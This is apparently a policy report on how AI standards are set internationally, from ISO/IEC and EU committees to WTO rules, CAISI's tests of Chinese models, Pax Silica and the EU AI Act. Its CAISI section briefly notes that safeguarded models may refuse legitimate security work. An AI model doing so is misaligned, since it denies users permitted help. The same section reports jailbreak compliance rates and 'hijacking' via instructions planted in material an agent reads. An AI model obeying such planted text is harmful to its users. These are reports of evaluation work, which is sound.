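ISO and IEC write AI standards together in a subcommittee called JTC 1/SC 42. Its voting members are national standards bodies, such as the American National Standards Institute (ANSI) and its Chinese and German counterparts, and each has one vote. A member proposes a project, and the committee takes it on if enough others support it and promise experts. These experts, many of whom work for companies, write a draft, and the national bodies comment and vote on it. It passes if at least two-thirds of the participating members that vote support it and no more than a quarter of all votes cast are against it.

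An international standard often takes about three years to develop, which is a long time in AI. ANSI runs the secretariat of SC 42, the ISO/IEC subcommittee on AI, so Americans should hear about new projects early, but early notice does not make American companies agree with each other. Büthe and Mattli did their research before SC 42 existed, and nobody has shown that the European advantage they found in standard-setting extends to AI.

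#### CEN-CENELEC JTC 21

Europe's joint committee on AI, CEN-CENELEC JTC 21, writes many of the standards that support the EU's AI Act. National bodies vote on them, and larger countries' votes count for more. When the European Commission has requested a standard, only the national bodies of EU and associated countries make the final decision. The British Standards Institution can therefore help draft such standards but has no vote in the final decision. An American company can send experts through a European subsidiary.

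The Commission then checks the finished standard against its request. Once it publishes a reference to the standard in the EU's Official Journal, companies that follow the standard get the presumption of compliance described earlier. This gives JTC 21 more legal influence over companies than SC 42 has. Its work mainly concerns high-risk uses of AI, such as hiring, while a separate code of practice covers general-purpose models. JTC 21 has also been slow. *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026) describes a July meeting of policy experts at which some participants counted the approval of the committee's first standard among the summer's successes. By then the EU had postponed its high-risk duties by 16 months, having committed itself by law to its own standards (B in the game) before it had finished writing them.

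#### The ITU and the Chinese evaluation initiative

The International Telecommunication Union (ITU) is a UN agency whose full members are governments, though companies can join and often write the drafts. Its study groups work mostly by consensus. Governments have the final say on any recommendation that affects regulation, and recommendations are voluntary until a country puts them into its own rules. Study Group 21 works on benchmarks for AI, and Tanner and colleagues report that a workshop on 8 July 2026 built on this work. A developing country that cannot afford to send experts to SC 42 may find it easier to rely on the ITU, where it already has a seat.

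At the same summit, the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), a state research institute, launched an initiative on evaluating foundation models, the large general-purpose models on which companies build other products. It invited organisations around the world to pool their benchmarks and testing capacity. Participation is voluntary, and there was no draft to vote on. The organisations that contribute the most tests will probably have the most influence over what the pool measures. CAICT could gain the advantage of publishing first if institutes without their own benchmarks started using its tests.

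Chinese attitudes to common standards are mixed. *World AI Cooperation Organisation established in Shanghai* (2026) summarises an analysis in which a Chinese research institute accuses the United States of exporting a single standard. The institute also lists harmonising civilian technical standards among six areas where the two countries could still cooperate. The experts at the July meeting were less hopeful about AI agents, and thought the United States and China might adopt separate standards for them.

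### What do world trade rules add?

An international standard can affect a country that voted against it. The Regulatory Review notes that the World Trade Organization's treaty favours rules from international private-sector bodies. Under the WTO's Agreement on Technical Barriers to Trade, a government that regulates a product must use any relevant international standard as a basis for its regulation, unless the standard would be ineffective or inappropriate for a legitimate aim. A regulation that follows the standard is presumed not to be an unnecessary obstacle to trade. Similar rules apply to the procedures for testing whether products comply.

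Peru used the WTO's Agreement on Technical Barriers to Trade to challenge an EU rule that allowed only one species of tinned fish to be sold as "sardines". An international food standard let sellers use names such as "Pacific sardines" for other species. The WTO ruled for Peru in 2002, and the EU had to change its rule. A country that loses the vote on an AI standard in SC 42, the ISO/IEC committee on AI, could face a similar complaint if its own regulation ignored that standard.

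A standard counts as an international standard under WTO rules only if it comes from a body open to all WTO members. In a 2012 case about dolphin-safe tuna, the WTO's appeal judges denied this status to an agreement that new countries could join only by invitation. The Network has ten members, and other countries have no general right to join, so a regulator could hardly cite its guidance as an international standard. SC 42 is open to every country's standards body, which gives American officials a good reason to take CAISI's methods there, even though China would also have a vote.

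These WTO rules are weaker for AI than for goods such as fish. They would apply to the software in a car or a medical device, because those are goods. But a model that people use over the internet looks more like a service, and WTO rules on services are looser. A government can also defend a stricter test on national security grounds. The WTO has had no working appeals court since December 2019, because the United States blocked the appointment of judges, so a government that loses a case can usually stall the ruling by appealing. Cautious lawyers still have a reason to copy international standards, but a determined government could ignore those standards for a long time.

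### The companies' proposal at the G7

The heads of three AI companies proposed a different forum on 17 June 2026, at a closed lunch during the G7 summit in France. PYMNTS's *Leading AI Execs Call for U.S.-led Coalition to Set AI Rules* (2026) relays their remarks, partly from unnamed sources who spoke to CNBC. Anthropic's Dario Amodei reportedly wanted a US-led coalition that would exclude China and cooperate on chip trade and access to frontier models. Sam Altman of OpenAI called for an international forum to set "globally accepted standards for testing" and give impartial analysis of risks. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind wanted a US-led standards body that worked closely with other democracies.

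Globally accepted standards would be hard to achieve without China, whose developers make many of the world's most popular open-weight models. A smaller coalition without China would agree faster, but China would then have strong reasons to promote a rival standard through the ITU or WAICO, the intergovernmental body it launched in Shanghai.

Companies and governments gain different things from a common standard. A developer pays for every additional test, so it gains from almost any common standard and cares less which one is chosen. Amodei asked the leaders to "resist the temptation to splinter". For a government, accepting another country's standard could mean giving up its own list of dangers. Canada's Mark Carney reportedly agreed that the United States could lead on standards, even though the order cutting foreigners off from Fable 5 and Mythos 5 had been issued only five days earlier.

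Tom Wheeler, a former head of the US communications regulator, called the offer "obviously self-serving" in Brookings' *G7 should accept AI standards offer, but make it enforceable* (2026). Wheeler expected companies to prefer narrow technical standards, which would let governments look active without changing how the companies behave. For example, a committee of developers might specify how to count attempts in a hacking test but let each company decide which score should stop a release. Wheeler still wanted the G7 to accept the offer if governments and civil society joined the process and someone enforced the resulting standards.

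Company experts do much of the drafting in SC 42 too, so their presence alone is a weak objection to the new body. They also know things about their models that outsiders do not. In SC 42, national bodies vote on the text and can reject it, which is the more important protection. In their reported remarks, the companies did not settle who would vote in the new body or whether a government could overrule a developer.

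Enforcing a shared standard would create another problem. Wheeler pointed to the Financial Action Task Force, which the G7 founded in 1989 to fight money laundering. Its standards work because countries that ignore them risk being blacklisted and having trouble with foreign banks. The obvious equivalent for AI would be losing access to American models. That penalty would make the standard effective, but it would also turn the standard into the conditional offer, or the threat, from the game above. Tanner and colleagues mention no new standards body in their account of what the G7 leaders adopted.

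### CAISI's tests of Chinese models

The AI Action Plan directs CAISI to evaluate China's frontier models and publish the results. CAISI had published results for at least five sets of Chinese models by the end of July 2026.

| Chinese models and publication date | Compared with | A main finding | A finding in the Chinese model's favour |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek R1, R1-0528 and V3.1, September 2025 | GPT-5, GPT-5 mini, gpt-oss, Opus 4 | R1-0528 answered 94% of openly malicious requests under a common jailbreak; US models answered 8% | Downloads of DeepSeek models had risen nearly 1,000% since January |
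| Kimi K2 Thinking, December 2025 | GPT-5, Opus 4, gpt-oss | 40% on one hacking benchmark; GPT-5 got 73.5% | Highest score on one mathematics benchmark, 93.1% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro, May 2026 | GPT-5.5, GPT-5.4 mini, Opus 4.6 | About eight months behind the frontier | Cheaper than GPT-5.4 mini on five of seven benchmarks |
| GLM-5.2, July 2026 | Mythos Preview, Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and others | 21.4% on writing software exploits; Mythos Preview got 57.2% | None of the public hijacking attacks worked |
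| Kimi K3, July 2026, with UK AISI | Unnamed US models | Reached step 17 of a 32-step attack on average; the best US models reached 28.5 | Completed the whole attack once in ten attempts |

NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* summarises the first evaluation, which used 19 benchmarks, some public and some private. The evaluation covered jailbreaks, wordings that get around a model's refusals, and hijacking, in which an attacker plants instructions in material that an AI agent reads. Agents built on DeepSeek's most secure model were 12 times more likely to follow such instructions than agents built on American frontier models. An American model, which Axios' *AI standards institute sounds alarm over DeepSeek* (2025) identified as GPT-5 mini, cost 35 percent less on average than DeepSeek's for similar performance. DeepSeek's models also repeated four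 times as many misleading Chinese Communist Party narratives as the American models did.

CAISI found that Kimi K2 Thinking agreed with Chinese Communist Party talking points about 26 percent of the time in Chinese, 7 percent in English, and very rarely in Spanish and Arabic. A ministry in Mexico that had read only the Chinese-language results would have greatly overestimated the censorship its own users were likely to encounter.

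#### How CAISI measures a gap in months

CAISI (2026) used item response theory, a method from school exams, to work out that DeepSeek V4 Pro was eight months behind. The method gives each model an ability, θ, and each task a difficulty, δ. The chance that a model solves a task is 1/(1 + e^−(θ − δ)), which is 50 percent when ability equals difficulty and rises as ability exceeds it. CAISI finds the abilities and difficulties that best fit all the results, giving equal weight to hacking, software engineering, natural science, abstract reasoning and mathematics.

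CAISI reports ability on a scale where each 400-point increase means ten times the odds of solving a task. GPT-5.5 scored 1260 and DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 800. The 460-point gap gives GPT-5.5 about 14 times the odds, so on a task that DeepSeek solves half the time, GPT-5.5 should succeed about 93 percent of the time. CAISI then looked for an American model with roughly DeepSeek's ability and found GPT-5, which was about eight months old.

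The equal weighting affects the result because the gap between the models varies by task. DeepSeek was at most three percentage points behind GPT-5.5 on the three mathematics benchmarks. On CAISI's private software test, it scored 44 percent, compared with 78 percent for GPT-5.5, and on one hacking benchmark it scored an estimated 32 percent, compared with 71 percent. A university that wanted help with mathematics would therefore see a much smaller gap than a security agency would.

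Other estimates are close to CAISI's. The Council on Foreign Relations' *DeepSeek V4 Signals a New Phase in the U.S.-China AI Rivalry* cites estimates that the United States leads China by about seven months, and quotes DeepSeek's admission that it trailed the best models by three to six months. CAISI interpreted DeepSeek's benchmark scores as a claim to be only about two months behind, which made DeepSeek appear to claim more than it had in its paper.

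### Can a rival's test be neutral?

Commerce Secretary Lutnick used CAISI's first DeepSeek evaluation to promote American AI, announcing that "American AI dominates" and calling reliance on foreign AI "dangerous and shortsighted". Hartford (2025), in *The Demonization of DeepSeek*, called the report a political hit piece. Hartford, who makes uncensored AI models and so has an interest in the argument, objected that outsiders could not check private benchmarks and that CAISI had not tested American models for American bias.

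Keeping benchmark questions private keeps them out of training data, but readers then have to trust CAISI about what the questions contain. An institute with no stake in the contest could inspect them privately and confirm that they are fair. The objection about bias is harder to answer, because asking every model about Communist Party narratives is a fair comparison on that subject, but the choice of subject guarantees that only Chinese models can look bad. Hartford was wrong to suggest that the comparison had no other open models, since it included OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss.

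CAISI's measurements look more careful than Lutnick's comments, and they include findings favorable to a Chinese model that an agency interested only in propaganda would have left out. CAISI chose its benchmarks for DeepSeek V4 Pro before it saw the results, and it reproduced one of the developer's own scores to check its setup. For CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026), the testers used a prompt from the Chinese developer that raised the model's mathematics scores by 5 to 10 percent. They rated its overall ability as equal to that of GPT-5.2, which was then about six months old, and its hacking ability as equal to that of a model only about four months old. They also judged it probably more resistant to hijacking than other open-weight models.

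CAISI tested the closed American models with some of their safeguards switched off, which makes the American lead in hacking look larger than customers would find it. This suits national security testers for the reasons given earlier, but a bank in Jakarta that buys the public version gets the safeguards too, and may find that the model refuses legitimate security work. GLM-5.2, by contrast, refused none of the ten exploit-writing tasks in CAISI's safeguards test, and users who download such a model can also remove its refusals.

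Britain provided a useful second check on Kimi K3, though it depends on American goodwill for access to other models. UK AISI and CAISI's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) warns that the simulated network had no active defenders and that the overall estimate of hacking ability came from a single benchmark of 41 tasks. Shen (2026) reports in *China’s Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows* that Kimi K3 scored 32.2 percent on that benchmark, against an average of 76.2 percent for the leading American models. The two institutes did not name those models, so nobody else can repeat the comparison exactly. GLM-5.2's score rose from 21.4 percent in CAISI's own report to 24 percent in the joint one. That change is small compared with the 44-point gap between Kimi K3 and the American models, but it could matter if a law set a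 threshold at 22 percent.

CAISI's choice of what to publish is a bigger problem than its testing. The June 2026 pause on its reports evidently did not last for Chinese models. Reports on GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3 came out in July, and NIST lists a later item on GLM-5.3, which Z.ai released in August. The Associated Press was therefore too broad when it said in November that CAISI was still not publishing its research. These reports include American models for comparison, and the scores mostly favor them, but CAISI has published no comparable account of an American model's weaknesses since the pause began. Foreign ministries that rely on CAISI now have a one-sided record, as critics of the pause had reason to fear.

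A Chinese institute could try to correct the balance by testing American models, but it would have less access to them than CAISI had to GLM-5.2, which it downloaded and ran on its own servers. CAICT cannot download GPT-5.5 or ask its developer to switch off the safeguards, so its tests would probably underestimate what the model can do. Pooling benchmarks, as CAICT has proposed, would not solve this, because it would not give CAICT any more access to the model.

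## What does Washington offer partner governments, and what does it ask of them?

To win a government's support, the United States can offer early access to new models, license exports of advanced chips, arrange loans for data centres and bring foreign companies into American supply chains. The Trump administration made this a policy in its AI Action Plan of July 2025, which called for exporting the full American "stack" (hardware, models, software, applications and standards) to every country willing to join an American AI alliance. Officials feared that countries unable to buy American systems would turn to rivals.

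Standards are on that list because a health ministry that buys a complete American system will probably keep the security settings and tests that come with it, since replacing them costs money. In a statement from the International Trade Administration, the Commerce Department's export promotion agency, Under Secretary William Kimmitt said he hoped the next generation of AI infrastructure would be built on "American technology, standards, and values".

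Under the plan, allies should in return adopt export controls like the American ones, and their companies should not sell China what American companies may not. If their companies made such sales anyway, the plan proposed tariffs and wider use of the Foreign Direct Product Rule, which applies American export controls to goods made abroad with American technology.

### From Paris to New Delhi

In Paris on 11 February 2025, Vice President Vance told other governments that he had come to talk about AI opportunity, not AI safety. He urged them to regulate lightly and said the United States "cannot and will not accept" foreign governments putting more pressure on its technology companies. He also warned them against buying from authoritarian states, which he thought would use the sale to infiltrate their information networks. He said America wanted partners but announced no programme to help them.

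Michael Kratsios, the president's science and technology adviser, spoke much more about partners' needs at the next summit, in New Delhi in February 2026. Kratsios (2026), in *Remarks by Director Michael Kratsios at the India AI Impact Summit*, called strategic autonomy "a necessity for independent nations" and offered American help in achieving it. He said of the infrastructure that American companies would build abroad, "They build it; it's yours." He thought no country could realistically be self-sufficient, so autonomy to him meant buying the best components now while domestic companies develop their own.

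That is a fair description of a data centre and its chips. It fits a closed model less well, because the developer can switch the model off, as happened to foreign users of Fable 5 and Mythos 5 four months later. An American open-weight model would give a country more autonomy, because the country keeps its own copy, but it would still need Washington's permission to buy more advanced chips.

Kratsios repeated much of Vance's message at the summit, saying that the administration "totally" rejected global governance of AI and complaining of an "atmosphere of fear" at the United Nations. But he also accepted that developing countries lacked money and skilled staff, and announced programmes meant to supply both.

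### What have partners received so far?

| Programme | What a partner can receive | Public money | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| American AI Exports Program | Ready-made American packages, with US officials helping to arrange the sale | Referrals to federal lenders | 33 groups of companies chosen in November |
| National Champions Initiative | A role for local AI companies in American-supplied systems | No figure at the launch | Announced in February 2026 |
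| Tech Prosperity Corps (Tech Corps) | American volunteers to help public services use AI | No figure at the launch | Announced in February 2026 |
| Pax Silica | Joint projects and working groups on supply chains | $250 million intended, up to $50 million of it for a cargo-tracking system | At least 26 signatories; no award confirmed by mid-November |
| Chip licences for Qatar | Permission to import up to 300,000 advanced chips | None; the buyers pay | Agreed on 23 November, running through 2028 |

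The American AI Exports Program, renamed the American SI Exports Program in the autumn, carries out an executive order of 23 July 2025. From April to June 2026, groups of companies could propose packages covering every layer from hardware to applications. They submitted 78 applications, according to the International Trade Administration's *Commerce Statement on Application Conclusion, Next Steps* (2026). The Commerce Department named the first 33 groups on 16 November, almost 16 months after the order. Nineteen companies lead these groups, according to Free Press Journal's *Microsoft, IBM, Snowflake Among Firms Led By Indian American CEOs Selected* (2026).

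Under the process described in *Salesforce joins the American SI Exports list of 33 consortia* (Stan, 2026), American commercial diplomats would show a "menu" of packages to, say, an agriculture ministry that wants a system to advise farmers. If the ministry chose one, US officials would prioritize the negotiations, and the sellers would get a faster export control review and a priority referral for federal financing. The ministry would mainly gain a quicker purchase, since the lender could still refuse the financing and any loan would have to be repaid.

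*It’s Not too Late to Fix the AI Exports Program* (Winter-Levy and Tawil, 2026) warned in June that the programme might simply approve deals that industry would pursue anyway. The first 33 choices do little to ease that concern. Salesforce, for example, already supports government work in more than 30 countries. Sales to governments that had been about to choose a Chinese supplier would be much better evidence that the programme makes a difference. The next phase may suit small states better, because since 30 November companies have been able to apply for support for a single deal. A ministry that needs only a model and some security software therefore does not have to buy a full stack.

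The National Champions Initiative addresses the worry that American packages could crowd out local companies. Kratsios promised that no country would have to choose between completing its stack and developing its own AI. An Indian company might, for instance, supply the language model in a system that runs on American chips. In November the administration was reportedly about to name Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic as "AI national champions", but that is a separate plan for American companies.

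Volunteers in the Tech Prosperity Corps, an offshoot of the Peace Corps, would work with countries that import American AI. Kratsios also listed five sources of finance with new AI programmes, including the Export-Import Bank, the International Development Finance Corporation and a World Bank fund, but gave no amounts.

Chip licences are the most concrete benefit any partner has obtained. According to the U.S. Department of Commerce's *Commerce Department Announces SI Partnership Deal with Qatar* (2026), up to 100,000 chips will go to QAI, Qatar's national AI company, and up to 200,000 to data centres in Qatar that American companies operate. Qatar may therefore not control two-thirds of the chips. The deal also sets conditions on physical and remote access and requires operators to verify their customers' identities.

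### What does the Pax Silica Declaration promise?

The founding text of Pax Silica, the *Pax Silica Declaration*, is short and not binding. In it, governments agree to cooperate on minerals, energy, chips, data centres and "frontier foundation models". They also agree to reduce excessive dependencies, protect sensitive technology from outside control, and act against overcapacity and dumping. These aims match the usual American and European complaints about Chinese industry, though the text does not name China.

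In return, the signatories "will endeavor to provide access to trusted partners to the full stack" of AI technology. This commits them only to try, and a partner that doesn't get access has nowhere to complain. The signatories held their second summit in Washington on 25 June 2026, while the American suspension of Fable 5 and Mythos 5 still kept British and Japanese users off both models. When The National asked about this for *US expands Pax Silica consortium's AI footprint*, a State Department representative replied that American technology dominance and the protection of critical technologies were "not mutually exclusive". Jacob Helberg, the under secretary of state who launched Pax Silica, said that a careful approach to releases kept friends and partners from being attacked. On the State Department's reading, then, the United States can withhold a model from its partners without breaking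 its promise to them.

#### Who belongs to Pax Silica?

Published counts differ partly because several documents are in circulation. Tanner and colleagues counted 24 signatories of the original declaration after the June summit. That total includes the United States and counts the EU as one signatory, alongside member states such as Germany and Greece that signed separately. It leaves out Taiwan, which endorsed the principles in its own statement, and more than a dozen affiliate countries that took part in the summit. Bean's *The Purpose and Promise of Pax Silica* refers to 24 countries plus the EU and Taiwan, which seems to count the EU twice.

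Paraguay became the 26th signatory of the US-led AI infrastructure pact on 23 October, by the State Department's count (Prokerala's *Paraguay joins US-led AI infrastructure pact* (2026)). The United States and 34 other governments signed the separate June statement on AI opportunity, and ten governments, including the United States, signed the San Francisco Declaration on 15 November.

#### How much money is there?

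Bloomberg Government's *US to Put $250 Million Toward Supply Chain Investment Fund* (2026) reported that in March 2026 Helberg described an investment consortium with up to $1 trillion in assets under management. SoftBank of Japan, Temasek of Singapore and Mubadala of Abu Dhabi were to take part. The $1 trillion is the total such investors manage, and they have not promised to spend it on Pax Silica.

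The American government's own contribution is much smaller. The State Department announced that it "intends, working with Congress, to allocate" $250 million, according to Lokmat Times' *US State Department launches new USD 250 million Pax Silica Fund*. Tanner and colleagues traced the fund to money Congress had already provided for international work under the CHIPS Act, the 2022 law on semiconductor manufacturing.

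The first project to draw on it is Pax Pass, which would check and speed up shipments of chips and minerals through Panama. The grant notice from the Bureau of Economic and Business Affairs (2026) anticipates three awards of between $1 million and $50 million, yet lists expected project funding as $0. Bean gave the request as $50 billion, a thousand times too high. Bureaucracy Times, a small news site, searched public records up to 17 November and could not confirm that anyone had received an award (*Ten Nations Agree to Secure AI Supply Chains*, 2026). Awards sometimes appear in those records late, so the money may have been awarded anyway.

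### What do partners give in return?

Partners mostly contribute minerals, energy, land and stricter controls on technology. Paraguay signed hoping that its cheap hydroelectric power would attract data centres, but the announcement included no specific project, investor or sum of money.

The Philippines has gone further and agreed to an industrial hub at New Clark City, about two hours from Manila. *US, Allies Sign AI Pact In SF* (Maxwell, 2026) compares the hub's area to 3,000 football fields and cites government estimates that it could use up to 90 million litres of water a day. More than 70 organisations have formed a network to oppose it. Farmers and activists fear shortages of water and electricity, and say the project could displace hundreds of Indigenous Ayta people. A government that accepts an American offer may therefore face political opposition at home well before any benefits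 arrive.

The San Francisco Declaration asks more of partners on security. It calls on them to protect sensitive technologies, such as chip designs, and critical infrastructure, such as ports and power networks. It also calls for stronger enforcement of each country's own rules and proposes five working groups (Times of Oman's *US, India and 8 other nations sign San Francisco Declaration* (2026)).

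Singapore was among the ten signatories. On 15 November, the day they signed, the Bureau of Industry and Security, the Commerce Department's export control office, announced a rule that made it harder for Singapore to get advanced chips. *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) requires a licence to send them to Singapore, Indonesia, Malaysia, Thailand or Brazil, because officials see a higher than normal risk that chips sent there will end up elsewhere. American-owned companies that meet certain reporting conditions are exempt, so an American cloud company can equip a data centre in Singapore more easily than a Singaporean competitor can.

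The same rule formally abolished the Biden administration's AI Diffusion Rule, which had sorted countries into tiers and had never been enforced. In New Delhi, Kratsios had criticised the Diffusion Rule for putting partners such as India in a second tier. Singapore might now reasonably feel that it is in a second tier too. Smugglers do route chips through third countries, which is a real problem for the United States. But the timing suggests that membership of Pax Silica gives a government little protection from American export controls.

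### What does the June statement commit a regulator to?

In June 2026, Vance's preference for light regulation appeared in the *Joint Statement on AI Opportunity Partnership*, signed by 35 governments. The signatories said they "aim to champion a pro-growth regulatory environment that fosters AI innovation". They also supported policies that promote investment and planned to look for ways to export AI technology together.

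MLex's *US publishes list of nations signing Pax Silica AI declaration* (2026) summarised this as a commitment to "pro-growth policies over strict regulations". The text is weaker. It never mentions strict regulation, and the signatories only say they "support", "aim" and "seek". They do not define "pro-growth", set a deadline or agree to report on their progress.

A data protection authority's powers and duties come from national law, which a foreign ministry cannot change by signing a statement. If an authority that was about to fine a chatbot company dropped the case and cited the June statement, a court would probably find that it had ignored its duty. The authority could also argue that the fine was consistent with the statement, which calls for AI to be "secure and trusted" as well as plentiful.

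The statement could matter more before a law exists. While a ministry is drafting an AI bill, its trade officials or an American ambassador could cite the country's signature to argue against mandatory testing. The San Francisco Declaration may give them a regular occasion to do so, because one of its five working groups is to deal with pro-innovation policy. The amount of pressure will depend on whether the group only exchanges advice or starts to review its members' laws.

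### How has the United States pressed the EU to change its rules?

With the EU, the administration has relied more on trade threats than on offers. On 21 February 2025, ten days after Vance spoke in Paris, Trump signed a memorandum threatening tariffs in response to foreign taxes, fines and regulations that target American technology companies. The White House singled out the EU's Digital Markets Act, which governs competition among large platforms, and its Digital Services Act, which covers online content. In April the US mission in Brussels wrote to the European Commission objecting to the draft code of practice for general-purpose AI.

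The threats grew more specific later that year. On 25 August Trump threatened further tariffs and limits on chip exports for countries whose digital taxes or rules he considered discriminatory. On 24 November Commerce Secretary Lutnick told EU ministers that they would have to change their approach to digital rules to get relief from American steel and aluminium tariffs. On 16 December the US Trade Representative threatened fees and restrictions on European service companies, and named Mistral, SAP and Spotify among the possible targets. A week later the State Department imposed visa bans on five Europeans, including Thierry Breton, the former commissioner who had championed the Digital Services Act.

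The EU's signed commitments are much narrower than what Washington demanded. In a joint statement on trade of 21 August 2025, both sides agreed to address "unjustified digital trade barriers". The EU confirmed that it would not adopt network usage fees, which would have made large online services pay telecoms companies for carrying their traffic. It also said it intended to buy at least $40 billion worth of American AI chips and planned to align its technology security requirements with American ones. It did not promise to amend the AI Act, and the Commission insisted that its digital laws were not up for negotiation. The pressure continued after the statement, with Trump making his August threat four days later.

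The EU has postponed the AI Act's duties for high-risk systems by 16 months through the Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments that the Commission proposed on 19 November 2025 and lawmakers finalised in 2026. American officials had wanted lighter rules, but there were also European reasons for the delay. More than 40 large European companies had asked for a two-year pause in July 2025, and the technical standards that companies needed were late. The Commission made its proposal five days before Lutnick's demand in Brussels, although earlier threats may have influenced it.

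The Commission's power to fine developers of general-purpose models still began on schedule on 2 August 2026, and most of the developers it affects are American. If American pressure had been the main reason for the Omnibus, those companies should have been the first to benefit. US pressure most likely strengthened Europeans who already wanted a delay and achieved little where there was no such support.

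By mid-2026 the EU and the United States were also cooperating. The Commission signed the Pax Silica Declaration for the EU on 25 June, and the European Commission's *Commission signs Pax Silica declaration* (2026) presented this as a contribution to Europe's own technological sovereignty. In November officials expected it to sign the San Francisco Declaration as well, according to Free Press Journal's *India Joins US-Led Pax Silica Initiative, Signs San Francisco Declaration* (2026). European officials would then join a working group on pro-innovation rules with the US government, which had threatened them over their own rules.

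### Does the offer win influence?

The strongest point in Pax Silica's favour is that governments keep joining. It grew from a handful of members to 26 in about ten months, and the EU joined less than two weeks after the United States had cut Europeans off from two leading models. Bean listed the criticism that Pax Silica is unfocused, centred on the United States and missing Canada and Mexico, but still thought it the best-placed international group for advancing American leadership in technology, a goal both US parties share. Helberg has called it flexible and "a two-way street" (Prokerala's *AI security* (2026)). A loose group can also admit countries that would never accept a treaty.

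Signing requires little of a government, however, and has not stopped members from regulating AI. South Korea joined in December 2025, and its general AI law took effect the following month. The EU began enforcing its rules on general-purpose models five weeks after the Commission signed. These cases show that a government can sign American declarations and keep rules that Washington dislikes. Both laws had been adopted before they signed, though, so membership could still affect new ones.

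The money is also unlikely to persuade many governments. If the State Department divided its intended $250 million equally among 26 signatories, each would get less than $10 million. Kratsios put the four largest American AI companies' planned spending on AI infrastructure in 2026 at nearly $700 billion, and the whole fund would cover about three hours of that. Helberg would presumably answer that public money is meant to attract private investors, and that a small grant can do so if it pays for something they all need, such as faster customs checks. But Bean found few tangible results, and argued that Pax Silica needed concrete investments and groundbreakings by its first anniversary in December 2026. The proposed working groups are the closest thing to a public roadmap, and Bureaucracy Times noted that the San Francisco Declaration leaves open how governments will carry out their commitments.

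Washington has much firmer influence through chips. To buy the chips it wanted, Qatar had to accept checks on its data centres' customers and monitoring by an American agency. These conditions govern who may use the hardware, but they do not require Qatar to adopt an American view of how to regulate AI or to test models as CAISI does.

Access to frontier models remains the weakest part of the offer. Neither the Pax Silica Declaration nor the June statement gives a partner's testing body the right to examine a model before release, or assures its companies that a model they rely on will stay available. Britain signed the declaration but still had to lobby the White House in the autumn to keep UK AISI's access.

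## What do the European Union, China, Britain and the United Nations offer instead?

Washington's partners have no vote on how it controls frontier models. Omran Sharaf, an assistant foreign minister of the United Arab Emirates, said in Axios' *Trump puts allies on notice* that trusted partners should help design such controls, "rather than having something that gets imposed". The UAE is one of Washington's closest partners on AI, so governments with less to offer have even more reason to seek alternatives.

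The EU has a binding law on AI. China has founded the World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO), and Chinese companies give away strong models. Britain has proposed a "Manchester Compact" on AI safety, which it will promote in 2027 as chair of the G20, a group of large economies. The United Nations has a scientific panel and a forum open to every member state.

| | European Union | China | Britain | United Nations |
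|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who may join | EU members; the law also covers foreign companies that sell there | States that sign WAICO's founding agreement, at least 37 by the end of July 2026 | G20 members, if they agree | All 193 member states |
| What binds | The AI Act, with fines for developers | An agreement that creates an organisation; no announced duties for developers | Nothing yet | Nothing |
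| Who tests models | Developers, outside evaluators and the AI Office | Chinese institutes and companies; WAICO has announced no testing role | UK AISI, with developers' consent | Nobody; the panel reviews existing evidence |
| What a member gains | Information about models and power to punish their developers | Promised help with skills and applications | Advice from UK AISI and a part in drafting principles | A hearing and a shared account of the evidence |
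| Position in early December 2026 | Information requests since August | Agreement signed in July | Four proposed principles | One report and one two-day meeting |

### What must developers do under the AI Act?

Suppose a firm in Madrid builds a hiring tool on an OpenAI model. The AI Act gives OpenAI duties as the provider of a general-purpose model. It gives the Spanish firm separate duties, because the Act classes hiring as a high-risk use.

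Every provider of a general-purpose model must document how the model works, for the authorities and for companies that build on it. It must also have a policy for obeying copyright law and publish a summary of the training content. The Commission's guidelines count a model as general-purpose if it can generate language and its training took more than 10²³ floating-point operations (basic arithmetic steps), according to PubAffairs Bruxelles' *EU rules on general-purpose AI models start to apply tomorrow*.

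Above 10²⁵ operations, a hundred times as many, the Act presumes that a model poses a systemic risk. Its provider must then test the model, including by attacking it, and reduce any large-scale dangers. It must also protect the model from theft and report serious incidents to the AI Office. 1848's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026), a copy of a Commission press release, lists dangers such as chemical and biological attacks, hacking, manipulation and loss of control.

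These duties are broad, so independent experts drafted a Code of Practice that explains how to meet them. It has chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security (European Commission, *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, 2025). The safety and security chapter is meant only for providers of the most advanced models. A company that refuses to sign the code has the same legal duties but must prove in some other way that it meets them.

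The Commission lists 21 full signatories to the EU code of practice, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI. xAI signed only the safety chapter, and Meta refused to sign. The list includes none of the best-known Chinese developers, such as Alibaba, DeepSeek and Moonshot AI. Bertuzzi (2025), in *AI developers see EU code of practice confirmed, initial signatories released*, reported that signatories could expect lighter scrutiny and smaller fines, and that the US administration accused the Commission of forcing American companies to sign. Meta's refusal shows that a large company could decline to sign, though the Commission could not yet impose fines at the time.

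### What did the Digital Omnibus postpone?

The Digital Omnibus on AI delayed the rules for high-risk systems but left the duties of model developers largely unchanged. The European Commission's *AI Act* overview lists marking exams and deciding who gets a loan as high-risk uses, along with hiring. The omnibus delayed the rules for these uses by 16 months, from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. It delayed the rules for AI in regulated products, such as surgical robots, by 12 months, to 2 August 2028.

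The new law came into force on 27 July 2026, six days before the old deadline, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*. Its opening text (European Union, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, 2026) cites both late technical standards and slow preparation by national authorities as reasons for the delay. In March 2026, seven months after the deadline for doing so, only eight of the 27 member states had told the Commission which office would act as their contact point, according to *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (高, 2026), an article from the Chinese business outlet Yicai.

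The Omnibus also made some rules stricter. From 2 December 2026, it bans AI systems that produce child sexual abuse material or sexual images of real people without their consent.

### How has the AI Office used its powers?

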